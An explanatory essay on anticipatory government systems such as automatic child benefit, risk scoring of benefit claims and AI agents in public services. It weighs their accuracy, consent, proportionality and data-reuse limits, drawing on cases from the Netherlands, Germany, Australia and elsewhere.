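# Anticipatory government AI and whose interests it serves

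## What anticipatory public systems are and how they work

An anticipatory public system is a public-sector system that uses records to predict or detect a person's situation and acts before the person asks. For example, such a system can start paying child benefit when a registrar records a birth, without anyone filling in a form. It can also send a benefit claimant a letter asking for bank statements because a computer model ranked the claim as likely to contain an error. Some of these systems use artificial intelligence and some don't.

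In most public services, the citizen starts the process. Maia describes the usual order in *Zero-click government*, an essay for the World Economic Forum. A citizen applies, officials verify eligibility, and a decision follows. Putting the form online speeds this up, but the citizen still has to apply. America.gov, a new US government portal, also falls outside the definition of an anticipatory system for now. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, fees and deadlines, but Oberoi (2026) reports in *The US government now has an AI chatbot* that it only gives information at launch, with applications and renewals to follow from 2027. A program that checks an application against the income limit and approves it in seconds isn't anticipatory either, because the applicant started the process.

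Forecasting for policy is also a separate activity. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, distinguishes using data to understand what is happening from using it to change what happens when a service reaches someone. Among the examples in the OECD's *Building human-centred and proactive government services in the digital age* (2026), Australia's use of linked data to decide which places need attention is planning. Korea's pilot of automated phone calls to potentially vulnerable people is fully anticipatory, because software analyses the answers for signs of risk and staff follow up quickly. Luxembourg's profiling of jobseekers, which helps advisers judge who needs which kind of support, is a borderline case because a jobseeker has usually come to the employment office already. It still counts as anticipatory because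 the test is whether the person requested the action, and jobseekers don't ask to be profiled, just as people who claim benefits don't ask to be investigated.

Researchers disagree about whether a service can be called "proactive" if the citizen still has to do something. Some apply the term only to services that require no action from the recipient, while others use a broader definition that also includes services where the person confirms a prefilled form.

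### One claim, from record to flag

Suppose a woman with two children works shifts in a care home and receives a benefit that depends on her income. The benefits office has her claim, the tax authority records the wages her employer reports each month, and the population register lists who lives at her address. Software links these records by personal number if the country has one, and otherwise by name and date of birth, which is less reliable. One month her employer files late, so the next month's file contains two months' wages.

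The office can now apply a fixed rule or a trained model. Officials write a fixed rule themselves, such as one that selects every claim where the reported wages exceed the declared wages by more than a tenth. To build a trained model, analysts give software several thousand claims that officials have already checked, with the result of each check, and the software finds which combinations of facts went with which result.

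A model's target is the recorded outcome it learns to predict, which may differ from what the agency cares about. Here the agency may care about fraud, but the target is "an official recorded an overpayment", which also covers honest mistakes and perhaps errors by the office itself. The gap is wider in child protection, where the agency wants to know whether a child will come to harm, but its records show whether officials later took the child into care.

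Some of the facts that go into the model are proxies, which stand in for other facts. For example, a postcode can stand in for ethnic origin where people of one origin live close together, so deleting the ethnic origin column doesn't remove that information.

For this claim the model produces a risk score, a number that ranks cases by how likely it finds the target. Say the score is 0.71. The office has set its threshold, the score above which it flags a case, at 0.65. That figure may reflect how many checks the staff can manage in a month as much as any view about fairness. (In the birth example there is no score to speak of. The registration is the trigger, and the payment follows.)

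A flag only selects a case, and the office decides separately what to do about it. The office might ask for payslips, send an inspector, or stop the payments until the claimant replies. This decision probably matters more to the claimant than anything about the model. An official may also carry out human review, which means examining the case with the power to depart from the system's result.

In the last step, the official records the outcome. If the woman sends her payslips, the official notes that the claim was correct. If the letter goes to an old address and she misses the deadline, the official may end the claim and note an overpayment, although she never misreported anything. Either entry can end up in the data for the next model. Since officials mostly check the claims that the system flags, the next model learns mostly about the kinds of people the last one flagged.

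*PPPS'2023* (2023), a workshop on proactive and personalised services, raised a related worry that the heavy automated processing such services need leaves citizens and officials with less control over finding and correcting errors. In an ordinary application the claimant at least sees the figures she enters, but here the wrong figure went from an employer to a tax office to a benefits office without her seeing it.

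The same wage file could have worked in her favour. In one of Maia's examples, governments could start income support when verified earnings fall below the legal limit. An agency that can detect undeclared wages can use much the same records to find people who should receive more than they do, but policy determines whether it looks for both.

### Simple rules can do as much harm

Much of what agencies and newspapers call AI is just a fixed rule or a points list. A points list might give two points for a recent change of address and three for an earlier debt, and officials then check anyone with five or more. These systems have an advantage, because an official can read the rule aloud and a claimant can argue with it. But a points list may be based only on the hunches of the people who wrote it, and if nobody has compared its results with actual outcomes, its error rate is unknown.

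Simple arithmetic can also produce errors on a very large scale. For example, a person might claim a benefit for 13 fortnights while out of work, then earn 2,000 dollars a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year. A rule that spreads their annual income of 26,000 dollars evenly over 26 fortnights records 1,000 dollars in each, including those in which the person truthfully declared no earnings, and so produces a debt that doesn't exist. Australia's Robodebt scheme did essentially this in the late 2010s, without any machine learning, and the government later had to repay the money.

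### Three uses

Agencies put this machinery to many purposes, but three of them raise most of the hard questions about whose interests it serves.

A life-event service is a bundle of public services triggered by an event such as a birth, job loss, retirement or death. The case for it rests on non-take-up, which occurs when people entitled to a benefit don't receive it. Maia cites OECD estimates of non-take-up that range from around 20% to over 50%, depending on the benefit and the country. The OECD also reports that, on average across its members, only 31% of people feel they could easily receive public benefits if they needed them. People who struggle with the language, are under stress or have never heard of the benefit are the most likely to miss out, so waiting for people to apply puts them at a disadvantage.

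Governments can also use risk scoring to choose which benefit claims to check. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports the department's statement that staff will make all the decisions, along with concerns about bias, transparency and stress for claimants. Such concerns predate the UK test. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly demanded large repayments from thousands of families.

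Child-protection screening begins when someone reports a concern about a child. The agency uses records about the family to produce a score, which helps an official decide whether to send an investigator. The family did not ask for this and may not know that the score exists. A missed case can end in a child's death, and a needless investigation is a serious intrusion.

### The arithmetic of 100 claims

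Most disputes about these systems depend on a few quantities, which an invented example can illustrate. An office pays 100 claims, and ten of them contain an overpayment. The base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs, is therefore 10%. A model flags 20 of the claims.

| | Overpaid | Correctly paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 76 | 80 |
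| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The 14 flagged claims with nothing wrong are false positives. The 4 overpaid claims the model missed are false negatives. The hit rate, the share of flagged cases in which the outcome is found, is 6 out of 20, or 30%.

A random draw of 20 claims would turn up two overpayments on average, so the model triples the number of overpayments found per check, and a manager could fairly call it a success. But 70% of the people who receive a worrying letter have been paid correctly. A supplier might instead point out that the model wrongly flags only 14 of the 90 correct claims, about 16%. These figures all describe the same table, so anyone reading a percentage in a brochure or an audit needs to know what it is a percentage of.

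Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. With a stricter threshold, the office might flag 8 claims and find 4 overpayments, which raises the hit rate to 50% but misses 6 overpayments. With a looser one, it might flag 40 claims and find 8 overpayments, missing only 2 but checking 32 claims needlessly. No setting is correct on technical grounds alone, because the choice depends on how bad each mistake is and for whom. If a flag suspends a payment, a false positive leaves a family without money. If a flag leads to an offer of help, a false positive results in little more than an unwanted letter, but a false negative leaves a family without money.

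The base rate matters more than people tend to expect. Suppose only 2 of the 100 claims contained an overpayment, and the model still caught 60% of the overpaid claims and wrongly flagged 16% of the rest. It would flag about 17 claims, and only about one of them would contain an overpayment. A larger share of its flags would be wrong only because overpayments are rarer. Serious harm to a child is also rare, as is deliberate fraud in many benefits.

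In practice, the office checks only the 20 flagged claims and learns that 6 were overpaid. It doesn't see the bottom row or the four misses unless it also checks some claims at random.

### Who has a stake

The person whose record the system scores has the most obvious stake, but others in the household usually have one too. A partner's wages can trigger a check on a joint claim, and recovering a payment already made takes away money that children live on. In child protection, the parents' and child's interests may conflict, and the child usually can't speak for themselves.

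The agency wants accurate payments, manageable caseloads and results it can report upwards. Taxpayers lose money to both overpayments and pointless checks. They also pay when a system works as promised. The OECD notes that finding everyone who qualifies raises take-up by design, so budgets have to cover the extra demand. That gives a finance ministry a reason to prefer systems that find overpayments over those that find unclaimed entitlements, regardless of what each would do for the public. Elected politicians set the budget and have to answer for any scandal, often years after someone else announced the savings.

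Suppliers have an interest in governments adopting these systems. In *How Agentic AI could reshape government services in Abu Dhabi*, Al Hammadi reports that two partners at the consultancy Deloitte see great promise in the technology, and Deloitte was showing its own AI products for government at an event there. The partners' advice, which includes keeping higher-risk decisions under meaningful human oversight, is sensible, but it comes from a firm that sells such products. Maia, who writes in favour of zero-click government, also runs a company, Colab. Agencies are not always well placed to bargain with such firms. Only 21 of 36 OECD countries give their agencies central support in buying AI, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026).

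### Where the idea came from and how far it has spread

Proactive government predates the current wave of AI by many years, and Taiwan took up the idea early. Shih's (2007) master's thesis, *A study for developing the model of E-government proactive service*, treated it as an extension of the one-stop government portal. Linders and Wang (2013), in *Proactive e-governance*, wrote about "flipping the service delivery model" in Taiwan. The ambition is now common. *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 'AI국민비서' 도입* (박, 2026) reports that South Korea's government plans to use a personal AI assistant from 2027 to find the right services for people first, instead of relying on them to find and apply for services themselves.

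Anticipatory systems can't be properly counted from public records, because only 6 of the 36 member countries in the OECD's data keep an open register of the algorithms their governments use. The OECD found AI in use somewhere in government in 35 of those countries, and in public services in 27. But these figures cover 2023 and 2024, leave out Germany and the United States, and don't distinguish chatbots from fraud models. They also miss systems that use fixed rules and that nobody labels as AI. Proactiveness ranks fifth of the six dimensions in the OECD's index of digital government, which suggests that governments have still put much less into practice than they have planned.

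The newest development is the AI agent. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes a system that can plan the steps towards a goal and use other software to carry them out, while a person sets the goal and the limits. In July 2026 the emirate of Ajman announced the first renewal of a trade licence in the United Arab Emirates using an AI agent. According to Al Bayan's *عجمان تطلق خدمات حكومية للمتعاملين بلا واجهة مدعومة بالذكاء الاصطناعي الوكيل* (2026), the system notifies the trader before the licence expires and passes the trader to an assistant in the government's app. If the commercial lease also needs renewing, the service directs the trader to a second department for that step, then returns to the licence. The trader makes the decision at each main step.

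Ukraine's system has reached more people. Its government app, Diia, gained an AI agent in May 2026, and the agent reached 3 million citizens in its first month, according to the ministry's figure in EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month*. At launch, the agent could produce residence certificates for adults and children and accept payment for traffic fines. Only the fines service is anticipatory, since users have to request certificates, while the agent notifies them of a fine unprompted and includes a payment link, as the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* explains. This saves drivers some trouble and presumably helps the state collect the money. A foreign supplier is also involved, because the agent runs on Google's Gemini model, according to Dovhaniuk's *“Diia” launched its own AI agent in the application*.

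Some governments have larger plans. Gokulan reports in *UAE's next AI leap* that the Emirati government wants agents to transform half of its sectors, services and processes within two years and has named 17 partners for the work. In Britain, the government announcement *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* proposes agents that might one day update a driving licence and register someone with a new doctor after a move. A national rollout could begin from late 2027. The company Anthropic is working with the British government on an assistant for jobseekers, who will be able to opt out at any time.

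These agents carry out tasks on people's behalf, and none of them selects claimants for investigation. Even so, the working group's members, who come from several governments, say the technology is developing faster than its safeguards. With an agent, the sequence ends in a series of steps across several offices rather than a single letter or payment. If the lease record in Ajman had the wrong date, the trader might first learn of the error when told to renew a lease that had a year left to run.

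## Deciding whose interests the system serves and when it may act without consent

An agency can decide whom a system will serve before anyone writes software, when changing course is far easier, but many agencies don't. Philip Alston, then the United Nations' independent expert on extreme poverty, wrote about the "digital welfare state", meaning social protection that runs on digital data. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* (2019) describes ministers who chose to go digital without consulting anyone, and officials who did so with no real policy discussion because they saw it as an administrative matter. He asks governments to consider openly "why, for whom, when and how" they make the change.

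A usable version of that question fits on one page. Before building anything, the agency writes down:

1. who should be better off if the system works, and what evidence would show it
2. who pays when the system flags someone wrongly, and who pays when it misses someone
3. what officials will do after a flag, and what they may not do
4. whether the person can say yes or no, and to what
5. who else may use the data, for what purpose and until when

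Identifying whom a system serves is hard because governments almost automatically name the citizen. Alston quotes the lofty aims of several digital programmes, then observes that digital welfare has often come with budget cuts, narrower eligibility and harsher sanctions. It helps to ask what result would make managers close the system. If they would close one that found more underpaid claimants than overpaid ones, it serves the treasury, and they should record that. That is a legitimate aim, but the agency then can't defend the system as help for claimants. The Dutch demand that fraud detection pay for itself went further and gave officials a financial reason to find fraud.

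For mistakes, the page should say who is affected and how, such as "a correctly paid family goes six weeks without money". Costs and savings can also fall on different budgets. In the Netherlands, landlords, health insurers, and energy and water companies tell the municipality when customers fall behind on their bills, and the municipality must then offer help with debts. According to the government policy note *Beleidskeuzes uitgelegd*, the savings from preventing debt go largely to employers, the health service and bodies such as the tax office. Municipalities therefore can't fund the work from the savings, and the national government plans to contribute 20 million euros a year.

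### Six actions, from a letter to a removal

The same flag can lead to very different actions. This table orders them by how much they constrain the person.

| Action after the flag | What the person can still do | What a false positive can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Information, such as a letter about an unclaimed benefit | Ignore it | A few minutes, perhaps some worry |
| Offer, such as a call from a debt adviser | Refuse | An awkward conversation |
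| Automatic grant, paid without an application | Return the money, if they notice the error | A debt, if the agency later wants the money back |
| Check, such as a request for bank statements | Comply, or put the claim at risk | Time, privacy and fear |
| Suspension of payment | Appeal, without the income | Rent and food |
| Compulsory intervention, such as taking a child into care | Go to court | Harm that money can't repair |

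More constraining actions usually do more harm, but not always. A letter about debts can be dangerous if a violent partner opens it. Actions also tend to move down the table. An offer is only an offer if nothing happens to people who refuse, so it becomes part of a check once an official writes "declined help" in a file that a fraud team reads. Software can move an action from one row to the next without a pause. Alston describes an Australian scheme under which jobseekers who missed an obligation could lose their payments without any human decision.

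The choice of action also affects whom the model should select. *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) makes this argument about risk scores in American criminal courts. It treats even pretrial decisions as a chance to intervene, and warns that the usual statistical methods can confuse a factor that accompanies reoffending with one that causes it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) applies the same distinction to anti-poverty programmes, which can select people by how deprived they are or by how much difference the programme would make to them.

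A household at lower risk of eviction may benefit more from a debt adviser's visit than one at higher risk. In an invented example, one household has an 80% chance of eviction, which an adviser would lower only to 75% because the rent exceeds the family's income. Another has a 40% chance, which the adviser would lower to 10% by finding a benefit the family never claimed. A risk score ranks the first household higher, but an adviser with time for only one visit would be more likely to prevent an eviction by visiting the second. The first family is worse off and its claim to help is no weaker, but it needs cheaper housing or more money, and the agency has chosen an action that provides neither.

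*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* also describes work that reverses the prediction to estimate the harm an institution may do to a person, such as an unusually long prison sentence. A benefits office could similarly estimate how likely an appeal would be to overturn each suspension it plans.

### Three kinds of control

Autonomy here means control over one's own choices, over what the state knows, and over whether to accept help. A system can increase one of these and reduce another. Child benefit paid without an application gives parents more money and so more choices, but the agency has to link family records to pay it. A tenant who throws away a letter from a debt adviser keeps control over whether to accept help, but not over what the municipality knows, because her landlord has already reported that she is behind on the rent.

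Acting for someone's own good without their agreement is paternalism, and John Stuart Mill set out the classic objection to it in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may force an adult to do something only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. He did allow an official to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the harm was possible rather than certain, Mill thought the man should be warned and left to decide for himself.

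A risk score nearly always describes a possible danger rather than a certain one, so on Mill's view a prediction of debt would justify a letter to the household and perhaps a phone call, but not compulsion. His principle doesn't protect everyone from compulsion, because he excluded children from it and because wrongly paid benefits arguably harm other people.

### Opt-in, opt-out and no choice

Most paternalism in public services works through what happens when a person does nothing, rather than through physical force. *PPPS'2023* describes a classification of proactive services that includes three settings: the person must agree first (opt-in), the service starts unless the person objects (opt-out), or the person has no say. The setting matters because people tend to stay with whatever already applies, which is called status quo bias.

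Opt-in gives people the most control and makes them aware that someone wants their data. It suits sensitive information and any help that brings an official into a person's home. But the people most likely to miss a form are also likely to miss a request for consent, so an opt-in service can miss the same people it was meant to reach.

Opt-out suits a grant that nearly everyone would want and can easily return. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the name "nudging" to steering people while leaving their options open, and they defend it partly by arguing that some default always exists. That argument is strong for benefits, because "nothing unless you apply" is also a default, and it saves the government money whenever people forget to apply.

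An opt-out relies on inertia, so silence is weak evidence of agreement. Organisations that benefit from inertia know this. For example, *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) quotes Facebook's request, during the drafting of Europe's data protection law, to delete the statement that silence should not count as consent. To use an opt-out fairly, an agency could ask a sample of people who understand the arrangement whether they would keep it, and let anyone leave in a single step.

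A system can also be fair when people can't opt out of it. People who deliberately misreport their income would be the most likely to opt out of checks, and in child protection the person at risk is the child, not the adult who would give consent. A system without an opt-out needs a clear law behind it, and people need stronger rights to object afterwards because they couldn't object beforehand.

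Agencies should avoid relying on consent that people can't realistically refuse. The European Commission's draft of the data protection law ruled out consent where someone has no free choice or can't refuse "without detriment", and the final regulation singles out public authorities as bodies to which people are unlikely to consent freely. Alston notes that people may in effect have to give up their privacy to receive social security. In Kenya in 2019, the High Court let registration for a biometric identity scheme continue only if it was voluntary and services didn't depend on it. Nearly two thirds of the population then registered, but according to Alston, the government was reportedly threatening to take benefits and the vote away from those who didn't. The number of registrations is therefore weak evidence of consent. Making claimants tick a consent box to get their rent money is worse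 than telling them plainly that the law requires the data, because the box also misleads them about having a choice.

Under the Dutch arrears scheme, customers have no say over the report to the municipality, but they can refuse the help it then offers. This seems sensible, though it depends on the municipality using the report only to offer help.

*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes "consent assemblies" for cases where asking each person is impractical. A small group of citizens would study a planned use of data and decide on behalf of the rest. An assembly might ask better questions than a person hurrying through a consent form. But homeowners with savings could easily vote to share the data of tenants with debts, so the people the system would score should probably have most of the seats.

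### The case for acting first

Acting first can reach people who need help but don't ask for it. The Dutch national ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, has repeatedly raised concerns about how hard people with debts find it to ask for help (Nationale Ombudsman, *Hoe eerder, hoe beter*, 2024). According to a letter to parliament on the arrears scheme, about 82,000 people sought help with money problems themselves in 2024, and about 49,000 accepted it after a report from a creditor (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, *Preventie en bestrijding van stille armoede en sociale uitsluiting*, 2025). These figures give an idea of what acting first can add, although municipalities define acceptance differently.

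The best reply is that the scheme intrudes on many more people than it helps. According to *Hoe zit het met vroegsignalering in Nederland?* (2025), published by Divosa, an association of managers in municipal social services, only 20% of the reports that municipalities followed up in 2024 led to contact with the resident, and 35% of those contacts led to help. So about seven of every 100 reports ended with someone accepting help, and most of that help was a quick fix. The other 93 still revealed a household's money problems to the municipality. Evaluators for the ministry nevertheless judged the scheme effective and very probably worth its cost, but they couldn't support the claim about savings with figures.

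These numbers weaken the case for better prediction more than the case for acting first. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares improving a model with expanding an agency's capacity to screen people. It calls prediction a "first and last-mile effort", most valuable when an agency has little idea who is worst off and again when prediction is already good. The Dutch scheme falls between these stages, since it identifies plenty of people but makes too little contact with them. In a separate trial with mortgage arrears, municipalities reached about 62% of the people concerned, and a little over a third of those accepted help. The ministry is now paying for more contact attempts and a more personal approach.

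Acting first also can't help people who don't appear in the records. Pritadrajati (2026), in *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?*, argues that a model's accuracy is a poor measure of better targeting, partly because it doesn't fully account for households missing from the data. A family that sublets a room and pays cash has no rent account, so a model that looks for rent arrears can't help it. The family loses out if the agency closes its public counter because the model now finds people, so the agency has to keep taking applications.

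The argument for compulsion is stronger when it protects children. A six-year-old can't apply for protection, and the parent who would apply may be the danger. Even Mill would let the state step in. But a needless investigation frightens the child it is supposed to protect, and it tends to fall on families that already have many records with public agencies. The state can also act early without force, for example by offering every family voluntary support at birth.

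Taxpayers, some of whom earn little more than the people receiving benefits, can also reasonably expect the money to go where the law says. Alston doesn't dispute this, but he found that governments frequently overstate the scale of fraud and error. He cites evidence that apparent fraud often comes from confusion, complicated rules and mistakes that people couldn't correct. Following the law also means correcting underpayments, so an agency that invokes taxpayers' interests should look for those as well as overpayments.

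### The case against

Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, objects that algorithms profile millions of people every year, without prior suspicion, as a condition of receiving benefits. Alston raises the related problem that a decision affecting one person's rights relies on a prediction based on how a general group behaved.

Random checks also inspect people who aren't under suspicion, and they disturb more of them than model-guided checks do. In the earlier example of 100 claims, the model needed 20 checks to find six overpayments. Finding six at random would take about 60 checks, 54 of them on people with nothing wrong. This answers the simplest form of the objection.

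A narrower objection is that a model repeatedly places the burden of checks on people who resemble those it flagged before, whereas random checks spread it evenly. Alston warns of a future in which governments use unrestricted data matching to punish the slightest irregularity among claimants while sparing the well-off. Citizens can test for this by asking whether their government examines large tax returns as vigorously as it examines claimants.

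People also can't leave the state as they can leave a company. A driver who dislikes an insurer's questions can find another insurer, but a claimant has only one benefits office. Defenders answer that citizens have elections, parliaments and courts instead. That answer holds only if parliament has debated the system. India originally introduced Aadhaar, its biometric identity system, without a legal framework, and Alston points out that such gaps also remove the chance for public debate. The Dutch did better with the arrears scheme, since a 2021 amendment states expressly that creditors and municipalities need to exchange the data. Even so, the Nationale Ombudsman found that citizens don't know about the scheme, which makes it hard for them to vote on it.

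A less obvious danger is that official categories replace a person's own account of their life. Cordella and Gualdi (2026), in *AI public value creation*, studied SISFOH, the system Peru uses to classify households by poverty and decide who is eligible for support. They argue that such systems change the policy they are supposed to carry out. Officials turn a household's circumstances into data, sort the data into standard classes, and then let an algorithm process the result. Along the way, the decision comes to seem legitimate because a computer produced it, the policy's aim narrows to what the system can count, and officials lose room to adapt to individual cases.

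Suppose such a system counts a solid house as a sign of comfort. A woman who owns one but lost her job last month would say she has no money, but the system would classify her as not poor. Cordella and Gualdi worry mainly about what they call "algorithmic public value lock-in", in which a definition that a government chose, and could have chosen differently, becomes built into technical infrastructure that voters and legislators find difficult to change. After a few years, officials may treat the definition as a fact about poverty.

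Officials sorted poor people into categories long before computers, and often did it cruelly. According to Scientific American, Josephine Shaw Lowell, a founder of the Charity Organization Society of New York City, believed that even modest support created poverty if it was given without a moral investigation first. Her movement for "scientific charity" tried to separate the deserving poor from the undeserving, and its methods grew into modern casework. A published rule about houses is at least the same for everyone, and claimants don't have to seem virtuous to meet it.

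This reply addresses the complaint about categories better than the one about lock-in. Cordella and Gualdi studied only one system, and they say only that lock-in "potentially" shields such choices from politics. Still, guarding against it takes little effort. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*, a summary of their research, concludes that governments needn't avoid AI but should keep it open to scrutiny, revision and democratic challenge. They could do this by giving each definition an expiry date, so that legislators must renew it, and by letting officials record and act on circumstances the form doesn't cover.

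Data can inform these disputes but can't settle them. The Loop's *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles* points out that checking for welfare fraud sets the protection of public money against social protection and dignity, and that those values can't be ranked using data alone. Setting a threshold for flagging fraud still involves ranking them, so someone accountable to the public should choose it.

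### The legal test of proportionality

Courts in Europe and elsewhere let the state intrude on a right such as privacy only if it has a legitimate aim and the measure is suitable, necessary and not excessive. A suitable measure helps achieve the aim, and a necessary one has no gentler alternative that would work as well. Even a necessary measure is excessive if the harm it does outweighs what it achieves. A Dutch court used this kind of reasoning in 2020 when it ruled against SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud.

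A trial in ten Dutch municipalities shows how the first two requirements work in practice. Between 2022 and 2024, tax departments told the debt-help service which residents were behind on local taxes, and the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid had to decide whether to make this permanent. More than half of the people reported were new to the service. But the trial was meant to show that tax arrears were a better sign of serious debt than the signs already in use, and it didn't. The tax departments also hadn't always made the required effort to resolve the arrears themselves first, so nobody could tell whether sharing the data had been necessary. Staff who offered the help liked having a fuller picture of each resident, but the ministry ended the trial and, with it, the permission to share the data.

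Judging whether a measure is excessive is harder, because it means weighing unlike things. In 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar with some reservations. It found that getting benefits to the right people was a legitimate aim and that registering biometric data intruded on privacy only minimally. Critics, who object to surveillance and to barriers that keep people from their benefits, would not call the intrusion minimal. The test requires a government to give its reasons in order, but people can still disagree about how much weight each consideration deserves.

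Courts assessing proportionality can also miss the combined effect of several systems, because they usually examine one at a time. A claimant may face an identity check, an arrears report and a fraud score in the same month, each of which might be proportionate alone. An agency should therefore list the systems that already act on the same people before it adds another.

### Limits on later uses

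Data that an agency collects to help people can later be used for a different purpose. European data protection law restricts this through purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation may not reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Legislators can make exceptions, however. Alston considers promises that data will stay in one part of government "largely illusory", since a new government or an emergency, real or imagined, is enough to break them. He also mentions the legal scholar Jack Balkin's phrase "the death of amnesia", which describes a state that can store information indefinitely and hold it against someone years later.

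If Alston is right, the safest limit is not to hold the data at all. A municipality can learn that a household is behind on its rent without receiving its payment history, and can delete that information once an adviser has reached the household or given up trying. If the municipality must keep some data, the law can list the permitted uses and forbid all others, and a log can record who viewed it. Records of refused help deserve particular protection, because a suspicious official could easily misread them.

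Errors make deletion more urgent. *Beleidskeuzes uitgelegd* reports that municipalities didn't follow up 17% of arrears reports in 2024, and that 28% of those were unjustified. That is roughly one in twenty of all reports, or tens of thousands a year, counting only the errors that somebody noticed. A report may be unjustified because the household has paid in the meantime. Dutch municipalities are not allowed to process a report that doesn't meet the legal requirements, on grounds of proportionality. A wrong report does little damage if a debt adviser deletes it within a month, but a copy in another agency's files could harm a family for years.

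Linked systems can also change what an office is for. *PPPS'2023* cites research by Rik Peeters and Arjan Widlak on the Dutch civil registry, which they call a "digital cage". Automated links and poor data left local officials less room to handle unusual cases and shifted municipalities from providing services towards enforcing rules.

### One prediction, three actions

Suppose a city buys a model that uses unpaid rent, energy and insurance bills to predict which households will face eviction or disconnection within three months. It flags a couple with a six-year-old daughter. Of every ten households it flags, six would face eviction or disconnection without help and four would manage by themselves. The city could respond with a letter, a benefit check or a child-protection visit.

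A letter offering a debt adviser serves the family, and incidentally the landlord. A needless letter does the other four households little harm beyond letting them know that the city has seen their bills, so the city can set a low threshold for sending one, provided that people can refuse the offer without consequences. The letter works only if people respond to it, so the city should also try phoning or knocking on the door before it pays for a better model.

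A benefit check serves the taxpayer, but here the prediction is a poor reason to run one. Unpaid bills suggest that a family lacks money, and a family with hidden wages would more likely have paid the rent. Unless the city has separate evidence linking arrears to overpayments, the check is unsuitable, and there is no need to ask whether it is excessive. The check could also cause the couple's eviction if they miss the deadline for sending bank statements and the office suspends their benefit. The model's records would then show the prediction as correct. A check for unclaimed money would be easier to defend, but an offer to review the couple's entitlements would achieve the same thing without the threat.

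A child-protection visit is supposed to serve the daughter, but the model was built to predict eviction or disconnection, not danger to a child. If one flagged household in 100 contained a child in serious danger, visiting all of them would mean 99 needless investigations for each child found, and parents can't decline an investigation as they can decline a debt adviser. If the problem is an unpaid electricity bill, paying it is gentler and probably more useful, so the visit also fails the test of necessity. An official would need some evidence about this child beyond the arrears flag, such as a report from a teacher.

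The three actions also interfere with one another. Once parents hear that falling behind on the rent can bring a fraud inspector or a social worker, some will borrow from a loan shark to keep their names off the list, and others won't open the door to the debt adviser. The city therefore has to bar the fraud and child-protection teams from using the flag if it wants the letters to work. An adviser who sees an injured child during a home visit must still report the injury, but should leave the score out of the report.

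## Delivering benefits and services around life events

A birth is about the easiest event for a government to act on. A registrar records it within days, the parents want the money, and some countries pay the same amount for every child, whatever the parents earn. Germany pays 259 euros a month per child, according to an explainer from the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, but so far parents have had to apply for it. On 9 July 2026 the Bundestag voted to drop the application in clear cases, and the bill went to the upper house, the Bundesrat, as *Gesetz zur Einführung eines antragslosen Kindergeldes* (2026). Michael Schrodi, a junior minister at the finance ministry, says in his statement *Antragsloses Kindergeld* (2026) that the ministry expects the change to spare parents about 300,000 first applications a year.

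### A payment without an application, step by step

In the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Stellungnahme Gesetzesentwurf antragsloses Kindergeld* (2026), Germany's family benefits office, the Familienkasse, described to parliament the planned procedure for paying child benefit without an application. It starts when the federal tax office sends the Familienkasse a message about a newborn. The date the message arrives replaces the date of application.

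Software then checks whether the family qualifies. The main conditions are that one parent lives in Germany with the child and that the office knows a parent's account number. Under European rules, another member state may have to pay first if a parent works there, so the office also needs to know whether a parent works in Germany. It needs the employer's name too, because some international organisations pay child benefits of their own. The Familienkasse wants to get this information from the state pension insurer, but the connection doesn't exist yet. It therefore plans to start in March 2027 with families that already receive the benefit for an older child, and to add first children in November 2027 at the earliest.

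Parents also use the application form to say which of them should get the money, so without a form the office has to choose. It will pay whichever parent already receives the benefit for an older child. For a first child, it will pay the parent whose data are complete. If both parents' data are complete, it will pay the mother, since families name her in just under 75% of cases. Parents can change the choice, but only for future payments, which could matter a good deal to a mother whose former partner has already received several months' money. A Bundestag motion called for a way to correct the choice informally, online or at any citizens' office.

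If every fact is present and beyond doubt, the office pays. Otherwise the family gets the welcome letter parents get today, with access to a pre-filled application. The law does not give anyone a general right to payment without an application.

Small technical details determine who benefits. The Familienkasse wanted to collect missing account numbers from the agencies that pay jobseekers' benefits, and regretted that the government's bill had dropped the idea. Without this data sharing, some parents on benefits would have to fill in a form that better-off parents could skip. The Bundestag's finance committee later recommended changes on this point. The Deutscher Caritasverband, a Catholic welfare organisation, objected that the ministry's draft also left out child benefit under a separate law, for which parents must still apply in writing.

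Most errors come later, when a family's circumstances change but the records aren't updated. For example, a child may move in with the other parent, or the family may leave the country. According to a draft regulation from Germany's labour ministry (BMAS), if the right office doesn't learn of the change, it pays too much and then has to reclaim the money, and the family often suffers financially.

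### Form, offer or payment

McBride, Lume and colleagues (2023), in *Proactive Public Services*, sort services like these by how much the citizen still has to do. Two of the four authors work for Nortal, a technology company that advises governments on such systems, so their enthusiasm needs some discounting, but their case studies contain useful figures. For a child benefit, the main designs compare like this:

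| Design | What the parent must do | What the parent can refuse | If the parent does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-filled form (Germany in 2026) | Check it, complete it and send it | Everything, by not sending it | No money |
| Offer to confirm (Estonia since 2019) | Log in and add an account number | The offer | No money |
| Automatic payment (Austria since 2015) | Nothing, if the records are complete | Very little beforehand | The money arrives |

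Only automatic payment helps a parent who never opens the letter offering a benefit, but it also removes the parent's chance to decline. If a payment affects a person's tax or immigration status, offering it is safer than paying it automatically.

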